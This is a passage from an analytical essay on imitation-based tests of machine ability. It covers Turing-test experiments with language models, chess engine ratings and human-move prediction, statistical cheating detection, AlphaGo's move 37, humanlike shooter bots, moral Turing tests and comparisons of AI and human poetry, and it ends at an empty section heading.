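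Passing the test can set a lower limit on a model's ability. A model that repeatedly beats real people must be able to follow a conversation, stay in character and reply suitably to unexpected remarks. Jones and Bergen argue that superficial tricks of grammar and vocabulary wouldn't be enough, because the model has to seem more human than half of the people it is compared with. This argument is persuasive for conversation but much less so for reasoning, which the judges seldom tested. A score as low as ELIZA's hardly sets a lower limit, since a simple list of rules can earn it.

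### Games without a time limit

Temtsin and her colleagues think it is too early to say that any language model has passed the Turing test. In their experiment at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, they tried to follow Turing's 1950 instructions as closely as possible and let judges take as long as they liked. Each judge had two laptops, one connected to a human witness in another room and the other to GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model older than GPT-4.5. Only one of the 37 judges mistook the model for the human.

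Temtsin and colleagues also ran 37 games of Turing's original man-and-woman version as a benchmark. The judges identified the woman in 16 games, so the men fooled them 57 percent of the time. GPT-4-Turbo failed badly against that benchmark. The comparison also suggests that parity isn't an especially low standard, since the men's 57 percent over 37 games is well within the range guessing would produce.

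Temtsin and colleagues suggest that short time limits may explain why other researchers' models passed. Their judges took about 14 minutes on average to identify the computer, and very few finished within five. But they found no significant link between how long a game lasted and whether the judge was right. That isn't decisive, because judges chose when to stop and probably stopped early when the answer seemed obvious. Jones and Bergen's 15-minute games are better evidence against this explanation. Everyone had to play for the full time, which was about as long as Temtsin and colleagues' judges chose to take, and both language models still passed.

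The choice of model and instructions probably matter more. Temtsin and colleagues told GPT-4-Turbo to pose as a student at their university and to make grammatical errors, but also to answer "in formal language", whereas the successful persona in the American tests used slang. Nobody has run the Canterbury test with that persona or a newer model, so the two results don't contradict each other. GPT-4-Turbo's failure also doesn't show how capable it was, since a witness can sound stiff and still give excellent answers.

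ChatGPT 5.2, a newer model, passed a Finnish test that also had no time limit. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, had expected it to fail because it had presumably seen far less Finnish than English and because everyday Finnish differs a lot from the formal written language. In May 2026, 36 people played online, each as judge and witness at the same time. A judge's question went to another participant and to the model, and the judge saw both answers together. After each pair, the judge said which answer was human and how sure they were, and after at least three questions gave a final verdict. Games lasted 30 to 100 minutes, though the typical judge asked only five questions.

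The final verdicts were right 17 times and wrong 16 times, and three judges were undecided. This is close to chance, but with so few judges, the true accuracy of those who decided could be anywhere from about 34 to 69 percent, so the test can't rule out that Finns would spot the model two times in three. The software also helped the model by telling it to make each answer about as long as the human one.

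The model's persona came from ChatGPT 5.2 itself, after the researchers described the experiment and asked it to suggest instructions for a convincing imitator. It proposed a Finnish student or worker aged 18 to 35, whose aim was "not to appear intelligent or helpful" but to be believable as an ordinary person. The character could forget details, dodge questions and be inconsistent, and was to avoid understanding everything too quickly and perfectly. Jones and Bergen had found that models told only to seem human didn't readily work out how, but ChatGPT 5.2, when asked for a plan, came up with one that relied largely on appearing less capable.

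Colloquial language misled many of the Finnish judges. In 23 rounds they explained their choice by saying that an answer was in colloquial Finnish, which they took as proof of a human writer. They were right in only two of those rounds, wrong in 15 and undecided in six. One judge preferred an answer with a missing comma and a slangy verb, but the human had written the other answer, which advised buying Bitcoin at 18. In earlier games where people tried to pass as members of a group they didn't belong to, language had been the most reliable clue. It failed here because the judges underestimated the model's Finnish.

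Segersven and Henttonen conclude that the test measures whether a machine can pass as a member of a particular community, and that the result depends partly on what that community knows about AI. They mention a test among rock climbers in which a language model knew the slang and the facts but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. The model failed because it had no experience of climbing, and a person who had read widely about climbing but never climbed might fail in the same way.

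### Imitation across six tasks

Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) reported a much larger set of tests in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, published in Nature Human Behaviour in October 2026. They collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI models, then ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges. The three language tasks were writing captions for pictures, saying what word another word brings to mind, and holding a conversation. The three vision tasks were naming a picture's main colour, listing objects in it, and moving one's eyes around it.

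In most of these tests, judges looked at a single answer or a finished conversation and said whether it came from a person or a machine, without questioning anyone. An earlier manuscript of the study, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, defines a score called imitation detectability, which averages the rate at which judges recognise human answers and the rate at which they recognise machine answers. A perfect imitator scores 0.5, and one that judges can always tell from a person scores 1. Judges recognised 67 percent of human captions and 46 percent of machine captions, for a score of about 0.57. The score was 0.53 for word associations and 0.57 for conversations, and the vision tasks scored about the same.

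Such scores can reflect weak judges as much as a skilled machine. To check the judges in the eye-movement task, the researchers laid the same eye movements over different pictures, and the judges were right only half the time. Most people have never had to interpret a map of someone else's gaze. A simple program trained on examples could recognise about 80 percent of both human and machine eye movements.

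Human and software judgments also differed on which machines were good imitators. When two copies of the chatbot Blenderbot talked to each other, judges took them for humans 67 percent of the time, slightly more often than they did real people talking to each other. Yet Blenderbot was the easiest language model in the conversation task for the trained program to detect. People may have judged the conversation as a whole, while the program used statistical patterns in single sentences.

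Judges did far better when they could ask their own questions. In a live three-party version with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, they were right every time, even when the human witnesses tried to sound like machines. Zhang and colleagues give several likely reasons. Because of safety measures its developer had added, the model sometimes refused a sensitive question by announcing that it was an AI program. It also typed at a different speed from people using their phones. Another likely reason was a strength, since the model could discuss advanced chemistry and physics more easily than most people can. When the researchers tried another model with its safeguards turned off, the judges were sometimes wrong.

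Zhang and colleagues also compared imitation with standard measures of performance, though only for captions, and found little connection. A model called GIT scored higher than one called BLIP on the usual caption metrics, but BLIP was the better imitator. These metrics don't quite measure ability, because they compare a machine's caption with captions that people wrote. The result therefore shows that two measures of resemblance to people can rank models differently. It doesn't show how a judge would treat a caption better than any person's.

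An example in the manuscript more clearly separates being right from imitating people. A dog in a picture is so well hidden that people take it for a wolf. A machine that correctly answers "dog" doesn't imitate people as well as one that makes their mistake.

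## Chess, Go and shooter games: strong play and humanlike play

In a competitive game, researchers can measure a system's ability separately from its resemblance to people. They can judge a chess program's ability by its results. To measure resemblance, they can show the program positions from games between people and count how often it picks the move that the person played. The stronger of two programs is often the one that matches fewer human moves.

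### A strength scale with no human limit

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, who devised the system. A win counts as 1 point, a draw as half a point and a loss as 0. If a player has rating R and the opponent has rating S, the player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((S − R)/400)).

A player's expected score depends only on the difference between the two players' ratings. Players with equal ratings have an expected score of 0.5 per game, while a player rated 200 points higher than the opponent has an expected score of 0.76, and one rated 400 points higher has 0.91. After each game, a player's rating changes by K times the difference between the actual and expected scores, where K is a constant that sets how fast ratings move.

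In December 2026, Magnus Carlsen led the human chess rankings with a rating of 2804, according to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026). This was his lowest rating since November 2010, after he had just lost almost 20 points at an event in Budapest. FIDE, the international chess federation, adjusts a top player's rating by 10 points for each game point above or below the expected score, so he had scored about two points fewer than his rating predicted. Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura were each 12 points behind him, so Carlsen could expect to score just under 52 percent against either.

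Chess programs, or engines, get their ratings by playing one another. In February 2026, Stockfish 18, a free engine, was rated 3612 on a single processor after 2,800 games, according to *CEGT*, a set of engine rating lists (Schüle, 2026). Taken at face value, that rating is 808 points above Carlsen's, so he could expect to score about one point in 100 games against it. An amateur rated 2000 would do about as well against Carlsen. *Cheating Detection and Cognitive Modeling at Chess*, a set of slides by the computer scientist Kenneth Regan, puts the start of the "expert" class at 2000.

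The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because engines and people play in separate pools and rarely play each other. Even one engine can have very different ratings on different lists. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) gives Stockfish 18 a rating of 4093 in one variant of chess with shuffled starting positions and 3829 in another. So a rating of 3612 can be compared exactly only with other ratings on the same list. But engines' lead over people is too large to be explained by these differences, since even the engine in 676th place on Schüle's list was rated 3138.

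Elo ratings can still measure differences in strength at this level. The Stockfish project (2026) released Stockfish 19 in September and measured a gain of up to 44 Elo points over Stockfish 18, which means scoring about 56 percent in games between them. A grandmaster would lose to both and could hardly tell from the results which was stronger. Ratings only require opponents close enough in strength that each sometimes scores, and engines can play each other. Chess itself may impose a limit, since nobody can improve on perfect play, but that limit doesn't depend on how well people play.

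### Choosing the move a person chose

In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) measured an engine's resemblance to human chess players by how often it chose the move the person had played. They used games from the website Lichess, sorting players into nine groups with ratings from the 1100s to the 1900s and drawing 10,000 games from each. After leaving out openings and rushed moves, they had about 500,000 positions per group.

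They tested versions of Stockfish that could look only a limited number of moves ahead, the usual way to make an engine weak enough for amateurs to enjoy playing against. They also tested Leela, an open-source engine that learns by playing against itself, at several stages of its training. They based their own engine, Maia, on a design similar to Leela's, but trained it to predict people's moves. Each version of Maia learned from 12 million games by players in a single rating group.

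| Program | Version | Best match with human moves | Rating group it matched best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela | Weakest shown | 26.3 percent | 1100s |
| Leela | Strongest shown | 46.0 percent | 1900s |
| Stockfish | Search depth 1 | 39.1 percent | 1900s |
| Stockfish | Search depth 5 | 35.4 percent | 1900s |
| Stockfish | Search depth 15 | 41.1 percent | 1900s |
| Maia | Trained on the 1100s | 50.8 percent | 1200s |
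| Maia | Trained on the 1900s | 52.9 percent | 1900s |

The version of Maia trained on the weakest players' games matched human moves better than the strongest versions of Leela or Stockfish did, though either engine would easily beat it. Ranking these programs by how well they match human moves would therefore put one of the weakest programs near the top.

A weakened chess engine loses more games, but its mistakes aren't the ones people make. Stockfish matched fewer human moves at a search depth of 5 than at 15, and its strongest versions best predicted the moves of even fairly weak players. Someone who wants an engine to pass for a club player has the same problem as Turing's designer, who needed a machine that would get sums wrong in a human way.

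Greater strength can also make an engine's play more humanlike, up to a point. Leela's best match rate with human moves rose from 26 to 46 percent as it improved from a near-beginner. This is because many positions have only one good move, such as recapturing a piece, and competent people and engines both find it. But Stockfish's match rates at depths 11, 13 and 15 were almost identical, although its strength differed significantly between them.

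Engines play well largely because they search, working through possible replies several moves ahead. Search can also make their play less humanlike. When researchers added a small amount of search to Maia, its match with human moves fell by 5 to 10 percentage points. But a later program, Allie, adapts its search to human play, and searching raised its match slightly, from 55.7 to 55.9 percent.

The best published figure is now 57.1 percent, for Maia-3, which Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Chessformer*. On the same 884,049 positions, the original Maia scored 51.6 percent, Maia-2 scored 52.0 percent, and GPT-3.5, a general language model, scored 53.7 percent.

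Monroe and colleagues also used their new network design to add more than 100 Elo points to Leela, and versions of Leela with the new network beat Stockfish in several tournaments. They conclude that human compatibility and performance "need not be opposing goals". The design did help with both, but they had to train separate networks, one on human games and the other on games that Leela had played against itself. They don't show that a single player can be both superhuman and typical of people, and a player can't be both in positions where people rarely find the strongest move.

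A 100 percent match is impossible because the same amateur won't always make the same choice in the same position, as *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) points out. A program that always gives the most popular answer can match people more often than they match each other, as in Saxena and colleagues' test, but it never shows their variety. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) makes a similar criticism of move matching.

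### When good moves are evidence of cheating

Chess officials need to tell human play from machine play because a player with a hidden phone can get moves from an engine. Regan, an international master, developed the best-known statistical test. He told the University at Buffalo (2015) that the test determines whether the "cognitive style of a game" is nonhuman. People blunder and don't always find the best move, so too much agreement with an engine is suspicious.

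FIDE's rules provide for two stages, according to *Prof. Regan's statistical system explained* (Regan, 2025). The first is a quick screening, in which Regan's software counts how often the player agreed with an engine and estimates how much the other moves weakened the player's position. It combines these into an index on which 50 is normal for the player's rating and the standard deviation is 5. In his slides *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection*, an index of 65, three standard deviations above normal, is an amber alert, while 70 is orange and 75 is red.

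Screening doesn't prove that a player cheated, partly because in some positions it is easy to choose the same move as an engine. ChessBase describes an accusation based on a player's high rate of agreement with an engine. Regan confirmed the rate but showed that many of the moves were forced and that the agreement was normal without them.

The full test allows for this by giving every legal move a probability based on the player's rating. Regan's *Cheating Detection and Player Estimation* compares this to painting the moves on a 1,000-sided die, with more sides for more likely moves. From these probabilities, the software calculates how many engine moves the player should find and how much that number should vary. It then gives a z-score, the number of standard deviations between the expected and actual results, adjusted because decisions within a game aren't independent.

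As a simplified example, suppose a player's rating implies that they should choose the engine's move in 55 percent of 200 decisions. The expected number of matches is 110, with a standard deviation of about 7 if the decisions are independent. If the player matches 146 times, the z-score is 5.1. For a stronger player who should match 65 percent of the time, the same 146 matches would give a z-score of only 2.4. So the test flags play that is too good for the player's rating, even if a stronger person could have played that way.

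Regan's *Statistics and Analytics in Chess* requires a z-score above 5, or perhaps 4.5, before the statistics can stand alone as evidence of cheating. The threshold is high because officials test so many honest players. With 100,000 honest performances, a threshold of 3 would produce about 135 false alarms, while a threshold of 5 would probably produce none.

Because the test is this cautious, it can miss light cheating. If the first player in the example took only ten of the 200 moves from an engine, the expected number of matches would rise by 4.5, or about 0.6 standard deviations. A passing result is therefore weak evidence that a player had no help at a few critical moments. Regan's work became part of a dispute in 2022, when Carlsen accused the American grandmaster Hans Niemann of cheating. According to Time, the website Chess.com cited Regan to support some of its claims about Niemann's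 online games, and Niemann cited Regan's analysis when he sued.

This test reasonably counts strong play against a player, because officials want to know who chose the moves. The same calculations can measure ability. In *Littlewood's Law* (2013), Regan describes cheating detection as a by-product of a program that rates players by their moves instead of their results. This rating is also a resemblance score, but it compares players with an engine much stronger than any person, so it can distinguish an amateur from a champion.

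A score based on agreement with an engine's moves could still fail for players as strong as the engine. McIlroy-Young and colleagues found that the strongest versions of Leela and Stockfish in their comparison chose the same move in only 47 percent of positions. Leela agreed more often, 63 percent of the time, with the version of Maia trained on players rated in the 1900s. Using agreement with Stockfish to measure Leela's strength would badly underrate it, so the two engines have to play each other to show which is stronger.

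### Move 37

In March 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. Go players take turns placing stones on a grid and try to surround territory. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge. Strong players usually stay on the third or fourth line that early in the game, and some commentators at first thought the move was a mistake. Lee spent more than ten minutes on his reply and later lost the game.

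AlphaGo contained a network that had learned to predict the moves of strong human players. David Silver, who led the research, later found that this network had put the chance of a person playing move 37 at about 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo used such predictions to decide which moves to consider, but it also searched ahead and estimated who would win from each position. Those calculations favoured move 37 even though a human was very unlikely to play it.

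A player trying to win would be glad to find this move, but it would also give a judge strong evidence of which player was the machine. Suppose the judge knew that AlphaGo was certain to play there and that a person had a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so. If the judge had started out thinking either player was equally likely to be the machine, this move would make the odds 10,000 to 1 that the player who made it was AlphaGo.

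An unlikely move isn't proof of superhuman skill. Beginners play moves that experts would never choose, and most of those are bad. In the fourth game, Lee played move 78, which AlphaGo had given odds of about 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo responded badly and Lee won. A judge who took any such move as proof of a machine would have mistaken Lee for one. The evidence for AlphaGo's superiority is its overall results, which include move 37 as their most memorable part.

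The odds also depend on which people the network has learned from. *Matilda* (2026) describes a network in KataGo, a later Go program, that predicts human moves according to the players' strength and era. This network can give the same move different odds for players from different periods. A move that looks alien in one decade may become normal in the next if people learn it from machines.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

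In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tested whether people could learn such ideas in chess. They used AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that became superhuman by playing against itself, without studying human games. They searched its network for concepts, which they defined as patterns of internal activity that distinguished the lines of play it chose from those it rejected.

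Many of these patterns might already be familiar to chess players or too obscure to teach, so the researchers kept only concepts that seemed more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of human games and that a weaker version of the network could learn from examples. They chose positions that strongly illustrated each concept.

Four top grandmasters then tried to find the best moves in some of these positions, studied the moves AlphaZero preferred, and tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better on the final positions than on the first ones. They had no verbal explanation of the concepts and had to work them out from AlphaZero's moves.

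Four players is a small sample. If each had been equally likely to do better or worse the second time, all four would have improved by chance one time in 16. Practice with this unusual kind of puzzle might also have helped them. The result is encouraging but weak evidence about how much a typical grandmaster would learn, or whether the lesson would help in a real game.

Schut and colleagues' experiment supports the claim that people can learn some of a superhuman player's knowledge. Their conclusion that AlphaZero's extra knowledge is "ultimately not beyond human grasp" seems too broad, because they selected concepts that a weaker learner could pick up. The experiment doesn't show how much of that knowledge people can learn, or that they could use it as well as AlphaZero, which also calculates far more positions than a person can.

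Human players' Elo ratings can't show whether people are catching up with engines either, because they only compare those players with one another. If every grandmaster learned the same ideas from engines, their ratings might not change at all. Regular games against a fixed version of an engine would show it, but the engine is so far ahead that the human would need a head start, such as an extra piece, for the results to be informative.

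### Shooter bots that had to miss

The BotPrize was a contest to build programs, or bots, that could pass for human players in a shooter game. Hingston (2009) proposed the test in *A Turing Test for Computer Game Bots* and reported on the first contest, held in 2008. By 2012 the prize was $7,000 and the game was Unreal Tournament 2004, in which players score points by eliminating each other in an arena.

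Bots competed alongside a similar number of people. Each player had the usual weapons and a "judging gun" for tagging opponents as human or bot, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Artificially Intelligent Game Bots Pass the Turing Test on Turing's Centenary* (2012). The human players were therefore both judges and witnesses. A player's humanness rating was the percentage of judgments that tagged it as human, and the bot with the highest rating won the prize, regardless of its game score.

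Perfect aim helps a player win a shooter, but here it gave a bot away. A bot can get an opponent's exact position from the game software and point its gun there at once. A person has to notice the opponent, react and move a mouse, and usually misses more often when the target is far away or both players are moving fast. HuffPost UK's *BotPrize 2012* (2012) explains that a humanlike bot has to make mistakes, shoot inaccurately and show a human mix of hesitation and aggression.

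The Texas team's bot, UT^2, was one of the two winners in 2012. The team used simulated evolution to develop its fighting skills, repeatedly keeping and varying the versions that did best. Jacob Schrum, one of its makers, said a bot evolved only to eliminate enemies would develop perfect aim. The team therefore made UT^2's aim worse at long distances and during rapid movement, and let it improve as much as it could within those limits.

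UT^2 could replay recordings of human players to explore the arena and to escape when it got stuck against a wall or under a lift. In the team's tests, the recordings made it get stuck less often, because people had already solved a problem that the bot's own navigation handled badly. In this case, copying people made the bot more capable as well as more humanlike.

The Romanian computer scientist Mihai Polceanu built the other winner, MirrorBot. When it met a player who didn't seem to be an immediate threat, it briefly copied that player's actions. A human judge who jumped or turned might see the bot do the same, which looked like a social response. The paper *MirrorBot* argues that this mirroring contributed to the bot's success. Mirroring required little understanding of people, because the bot was copying the judge's own behaviour.

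MirrorBot scored 52.2 percent and UT^2 scored 51.9 percent, as New Atlas reported, while the previous year's best bot scored 37.5. The four human players averaged 41.4 percent. Two of them scored above 50, and the best scored 53.3, slightly more than either winning bot. The other two must have averaged about 30 percent, so at least one person scored below the bots' average of 34.2.

Judges met players only briefly, in the middle of a fight, and knew that about half were bots, so the human players could not be expected to score 100 percent. Gizmodo objected that they should have, and took their low ratings as a sign of the test's limits. The low human scores do undermine the 50 percent threshold that the organisers set for the prize. Judges rated each player separately instead of choosing between a person and a bot, so a bot that scored 50 percent was not necessarily as convincing as a person,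 and the human average is a better benchmark. The two winning bots beat that average by more than 10 points, but there were only four human players, so one or two unconvincing people could account for much of the gap.

If a bot with perfect aim had taken part, it could have topped the game's scoreboard by eliminating the most opponents, but each accurate shot would have given the judges another reason to tag it as a machine.

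## Moral advice and poems judged against human work

Moral advice and poetry have no built-in score, as chess and shooter games do, so researchers usually show people a machine's work next to human work and ask which is better. A machine can win that comparison. If an ideal judge is asked instead which work is human, the machine's work can at best be picked as often as the human's. Several teams have asked people both questions about the same kind of writing, and the answers often conflict.

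### The moral Turing test and its comparative version

In *Prolegomena to any future artificial moral agent* (2000), the philosophers Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser described a moral Turing test, an imitation game in which the conversation is only about morality. The judge just has to pick out the machine, so nobody needs to agree on a theory of ethics first. But a machine could talk well about morality and still behave badly, so the paper also describes a version in which the judge reads about things that a person and a machine have actually done, with identifying details removed.

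They saw that a machine could fail this version by behaving too well. Suppose 60 percent of people would hand in a lost wallet and a machine always would. Its honesty would help an ideal judge spot it, just as faultless arithmetic would.

They therefore proposed a comparative moral Turing test, in which the judge says which of the two is less moral. The machine passes unless the judge names it significantly more often than the human, so handing in every wallet now counts in the machine's favour.

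Allen and colleagues thought this standard might still be too low, for two reasons. First, because the result depends on the overall tally, a machine could pass despite doing some things much worse than anything the human did. They suggested a stricter rule, under which the machine must not be judged worse in any single comparison. Second, people often fall short of their own moral ideals, so even a machine that met the stricter rule might not behave very well, and we would probably tolerate less from a machine than from each other. The second objection applies more to the pass mark than to the score, because researchers can also report how often judges prefer the machine, and that figure can keep rising after the machine matches people.

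Thomas and Hussain (2023) argue in *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test* that both versions fail to test whether a machine acts morally, since even the second relies on descriptions. Someone can be good at explaining why we should help people in need and never help anyone. This limits what we can conclude from the experiments with language models so far, because they compare only what people and machines write.

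### GPT-4 and the philosophy students

Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) ran what was, to their knowledge, the first systematic trial of these ideas, reported in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*. They recruited a sample of Americans that matched the adult population in age, gender and ethnicity, and analysed the answers of 286 people. Each participant read ten pairs of short passages explaining why an act was or wasn't wrong. Five of the acts were moral wrongs, such as robbing a man at gunpoint or shooting a dog, and five only broke a convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral.

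A student in an introductory philosophy course had written one passage in each pair, and OpenAI's GPT-4 had written the other. The researchers chose the best answers from 68 students but kept the first answer GPT-4 gave to each question. They limited the length of GPT-4's answers but didn't tell it to pose as a person. They also corrected the grammar in both sets of passages and removed phrases such as "in my opinion". GPT-4's passages were still longer, averaging 405 characters against the students' 324.

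Participants first compared the passages without knowing that a machine had written any of them. For each of ten qualities, they chose one passage or said they had no preference. A participant's score for a quality was the number of pairs in which they favoured GPT-4 minus the number in which they favoured the student. The median score was 3 for intelligence, 2 each for rationality and agreement with the answer, and 1 each for virtue, fairness, trustworthiness and being a better person. There was no clear difference in compassion, emotion or bias.

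GPT-4 therefore passed the comparative test. Its lead was consistent across participants but fairly small. Someone with an agreement score of 2 might have agreed more with GPT-4 five times and with the student three times, and had no preference twice. When the researchers asked who had written the passages, only seven people guessed that a machine was involved. Most of the others thought undergraduates had written them.

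The researchers then revealed that a chatbot had written one passage in each pair and asked which one. Participants were right 71 percent of the time on average, giving GPT-4 a win rate of 29 percent. Their accuracy ranged from 58 percent for the passages about setting a fire to 82 percent for those about trying on a shirt in a shop. So GPT-4 passed the comparative test but failed the original one on the same ten pairs of passages.

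### Did better answers give GPT-4 away?

Aharoni and colleagues suggest that participants may have recognized GPT-4's passages because they seemed superior. In support, 68 percent of participants commented at least once that the machine's passage was more rational or less emotional. But when the researchers offered a list of possible differences, 70 percent picked word choice and 70 percent picked length, neither of which involves moral insight.

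Participants correctly identified GPT-4's passage 71 percent of the time, and perceived quality probably doesn't account for all of their success. By a rough estimate, they would have been right about 65 percent of the time if they had always chosen the passage they rated more intelligent as GPT-4's and guessed when they had no preference. Choosing by their average rating across all ten qualities would have made them right about 57 percent of the time. GPT-4's lead in quality was also larger for moral wrongs than for breaches of convention, yet participants were right slightly less often for moral wrongs (70 percent) than for breaches of convention (73 percent).

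Participants also thought it rather unlikely that a computer could ever surpass a human in moral intelligence, so they probably didn't reason that the more moral passage must be the machine's. It seems more likely that they associated a formal, reasoned style with machines, and that the same style had earlier made GPT-4's passages seem intelligent.

Later experiments have also found that people prefer a model's work to human work but can still tell the two apart. Danica Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-4o's moral reasoning with that of a representative American sample and of an expert ethicist. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports that participants rated GPT-4o slightly above both but could still distinguish its answers from human ones.

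*A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, August 2026) tested two older OpenAI models, davinci-002 and davinci-003. People and models were asked about 60 scenarios, including whether to push someone off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. New participants then tried to tell the models' answers from people's, earning a bonus for each correct identification. They were right 64 percent of the time when the model was davinci-002 and 71 percent when it was davinci-003. In dilemmas like the footbridge, where the harm is direct and personal, they agreed more with davinci-003's answers than with people's. For davinci-002 this preference wasn't statistically significant. The newer model was therefore better liked and easier to identify, although different people judged the two models.

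Garcia and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 disguise davinci-002's answers by shortening them and adding typing errors. Accuracy fell below 60 percent, and participants no longer slightly favoured the machine's answers in the personal dilemmas. The disguise may have made the answers less appealing, but this is uncertain because the preference for davinci-002 was already weak.

### Poems that readers took for human

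Brian Porter and Edouard Machery (2024) got a different result with poems in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*. They took five poems by each of ten poets, from Geoffrey Chaucer to the contemporary American poet Dorothea Lasky. They then asked ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) for short poems in each poet's style and kept the first five for each.

In one experiment, 1,634 people each read ten poems, five by a named poet and five by ChatGPT, according to a press release on Scimex, a science news site. They did slightly worse than chance at telling the two kinds apart, and were more likely to think a human had written ChatGPT's poems than the poets' poems. In a separate experiment, people rated poems on 14 qualities, including beauty, rhythm and wit, and tended to prefer ChatGPT's. Readers gave lower ratings when told a poem was AI-generated, eWeek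 reported.

Porter and Machery think ChatGPT's poems did well because they were easier to understand. When readers explained their guesses, they said more often about the human poems that something "doesn't make sense". Apparently they expected a machine to write nonsense, and so thought a machine had written the difficult poems. Ninety percent of the readers read poetry a few times a year or less, but those who reported more experience with it were no better at telling which poems were ChatGPT's.

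The title's claim that the poems are indistinguishable is too strong. In *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024), the computer scientist Ernest Davis found that nearly all of ChatGPT's poems had a regular metre and that most were in four-line stanzas with one of two simple rhyme schemes. He gives a rule based on form alone that correctly sorts about 88 percent of both the machine's poems and the human ones. An ideal judge would do at least as well on this collection, so the distance between the human and machine poems is at least 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1. Davis devised the rule after seeing the poems, but it also correctly classed 85 percent of the 702 poems in an anthology as human.

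One of the supposed machine poems in the collection was just the opening of Chaucer's *Canterbury Tales*, and another began with a whole stanza by Emily Dickinson, so readers who judged these poems to be human work were largely right.

### Why an advantage exposes one machine and hides another

People preferred the machine's work in both studies, but the two groups had different beliefs about how machines write. Many of those who judged GPT-4's moral advice associated careful reasoning with a computer, so they took its strengths as evidence that a machine had written it. ChatGPT's more accessible poems seemed human because readers associated clarity and feeling with human poets.

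In *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits* (2025), readers found the machine's text easier to read in about 70 percent of pairs, but they tended to assume that the more readable text was the human's. This assumption could mislead them, and those who received feedback on their answers partly unlearned it.

A judge who relied only on readability would be right about 30 percent of the time with the wrong assumption and 70 percent of the time with the opposite one. If half the judges held each belief, the group would be right 50 percent of the time, and the machine would seem indistinguishable from people even though every judge had seen a difference. Davis expects that the poetry readers would have scored very high if Porter and Machery had first shown them five poems of each kind, which might have corrected their assumptions.

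The philosophy students gave shorter and simpler answers than GPT-4, which may have seemed better because it offered more reasoning. The poets wrote more difficult poems than ChatGPT, whose poems may have seemed better because they were easier to understand. Both results are also dated, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are far behind the models of late 2026 and judges now have much more experience of AI writing.

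### The limit of what judges can recognise

Asking which work is better removes the ceiling at human level, but the results are still limited by how well the judges can recognise quality. Suppose there are ten points worth making about a moral dilemma and a judge can understand only six. The judge can tell that an answer making all six is better than one making four. An answer that also makes three of the others will seem no better, and it will seem worse if the extra three sound like confusion. Superior work can therefore lose marks here, as it can in an indistinguishability test.

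Something like this may have happened with the poems. Davis considers a real Walt Whitman poem in the collection incomparably better than ChatGPT's imitation, and says this is close to an objective truth. He also accepts that a reader might reasonably prefer the imitation, which is cheerful and shallow. A poetry professor quoted in the University of Virginia's *Do You Prefer AI Poems or Poets?* likewise thinks the preference may simply be a matter of taste. If so, the ratings accurately measured what these readers enjoyed, but they are poor evidence that ChatGPT wrote better poetry than Whitman.

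The problem is older than computers. In the 1920s the critic I. A. Richards gave his students 13 poems without the authors' names. As George Orwell later recounted, the students were cold towards a sonnet by John Donne and praised a poem by Alfred Noyes that Orwell called "spurious bombast". One student said a short poem by Gerard Manley Hopkins was the worst they had ever read.

Judges with more expertise should raise this ceiling, and Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) used such judges in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*. They took 20 dilemmas from The Ethicist, a New York Times advice column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, all published after GPT-4's release. They gave GPT-4 an example of Appiah's writing so that the two sets of advice would have a similar style. The judges didn't know who had written what.

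| Judges | Share of choices favouring GPT-4's advice over Appiah's |
|---|---|
| Online participants | 59.6 percent |
| MBA students | 51.3 percent |
| Academics and clergy with expertise in ethics | 55.5 percent |

Only the online participants' preference was statistically significant. Just 11 experts made these choices, and their result is compatible with a true preference for GPT-4 of about 34 to 75 percent. The experts' choices don't suggest that they saw serious faults other people missed, but the panel was too small to rule that out.

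The study is also some of the best evidence on whether judges reward substance or style. A published reply to Aharoni and colleagues, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes GPT-4's high ratings to its style, as the title indicates. This is plausible because GPT-4's passages in that experiment were longer and more formal than the students'. Style less easily explains the online participants' preference for GPT-4 over Appiah, because Meincke and colleagues had made the styles similar. But imitating Appiah's style may have made GPT-4's advice sound more expert than it was.

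In the main experiment by Meincke and colleagues, 219 people who saw only the dilemmas chose a human adviser over an AI 72.6 percent of the time. A second group read both pieces of advice with the sources named and preferred Appiah's 53.2 percent of the time. A third group read the same advice without the names and preferred Appiah's 46.3 percent of the time. Hiding the source therefore changed which adviser judges preferred more often, but it did not help them see faults or merits beyond their own understanding.

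None of these judges had to follow the advice or found out how it turned out for someone who did, so they rated how useful it seemed, which could differ from how useful it was. If two machines both gave better moral advice than any person, they couldn't settle which was better by playing each other, as chess engines can. Someone would have to judge which advice was better, and no computer could check that judgment the way it can check a formal proof.

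## Next-word prediction: learning from human text without a human limit

A machine gets the best possible resemblance score by matching people exactly, and this may take more ability than people have, even though it seems to need only as much. An actor who could play any doctor, lawyer or physicist without a slip, whatever the audience asked, would have to know more than any one of them. If perfect imitation does take more ability than people have, a machine that learns only by imitating people could become more able than they are, and a perfect score would be evidence of that.

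This is the most serious objection to a human-level ceiling. It also matters in practice, because the language models behind chatbots start by learning to predict human writing one word at a time.

### Scoring predictions

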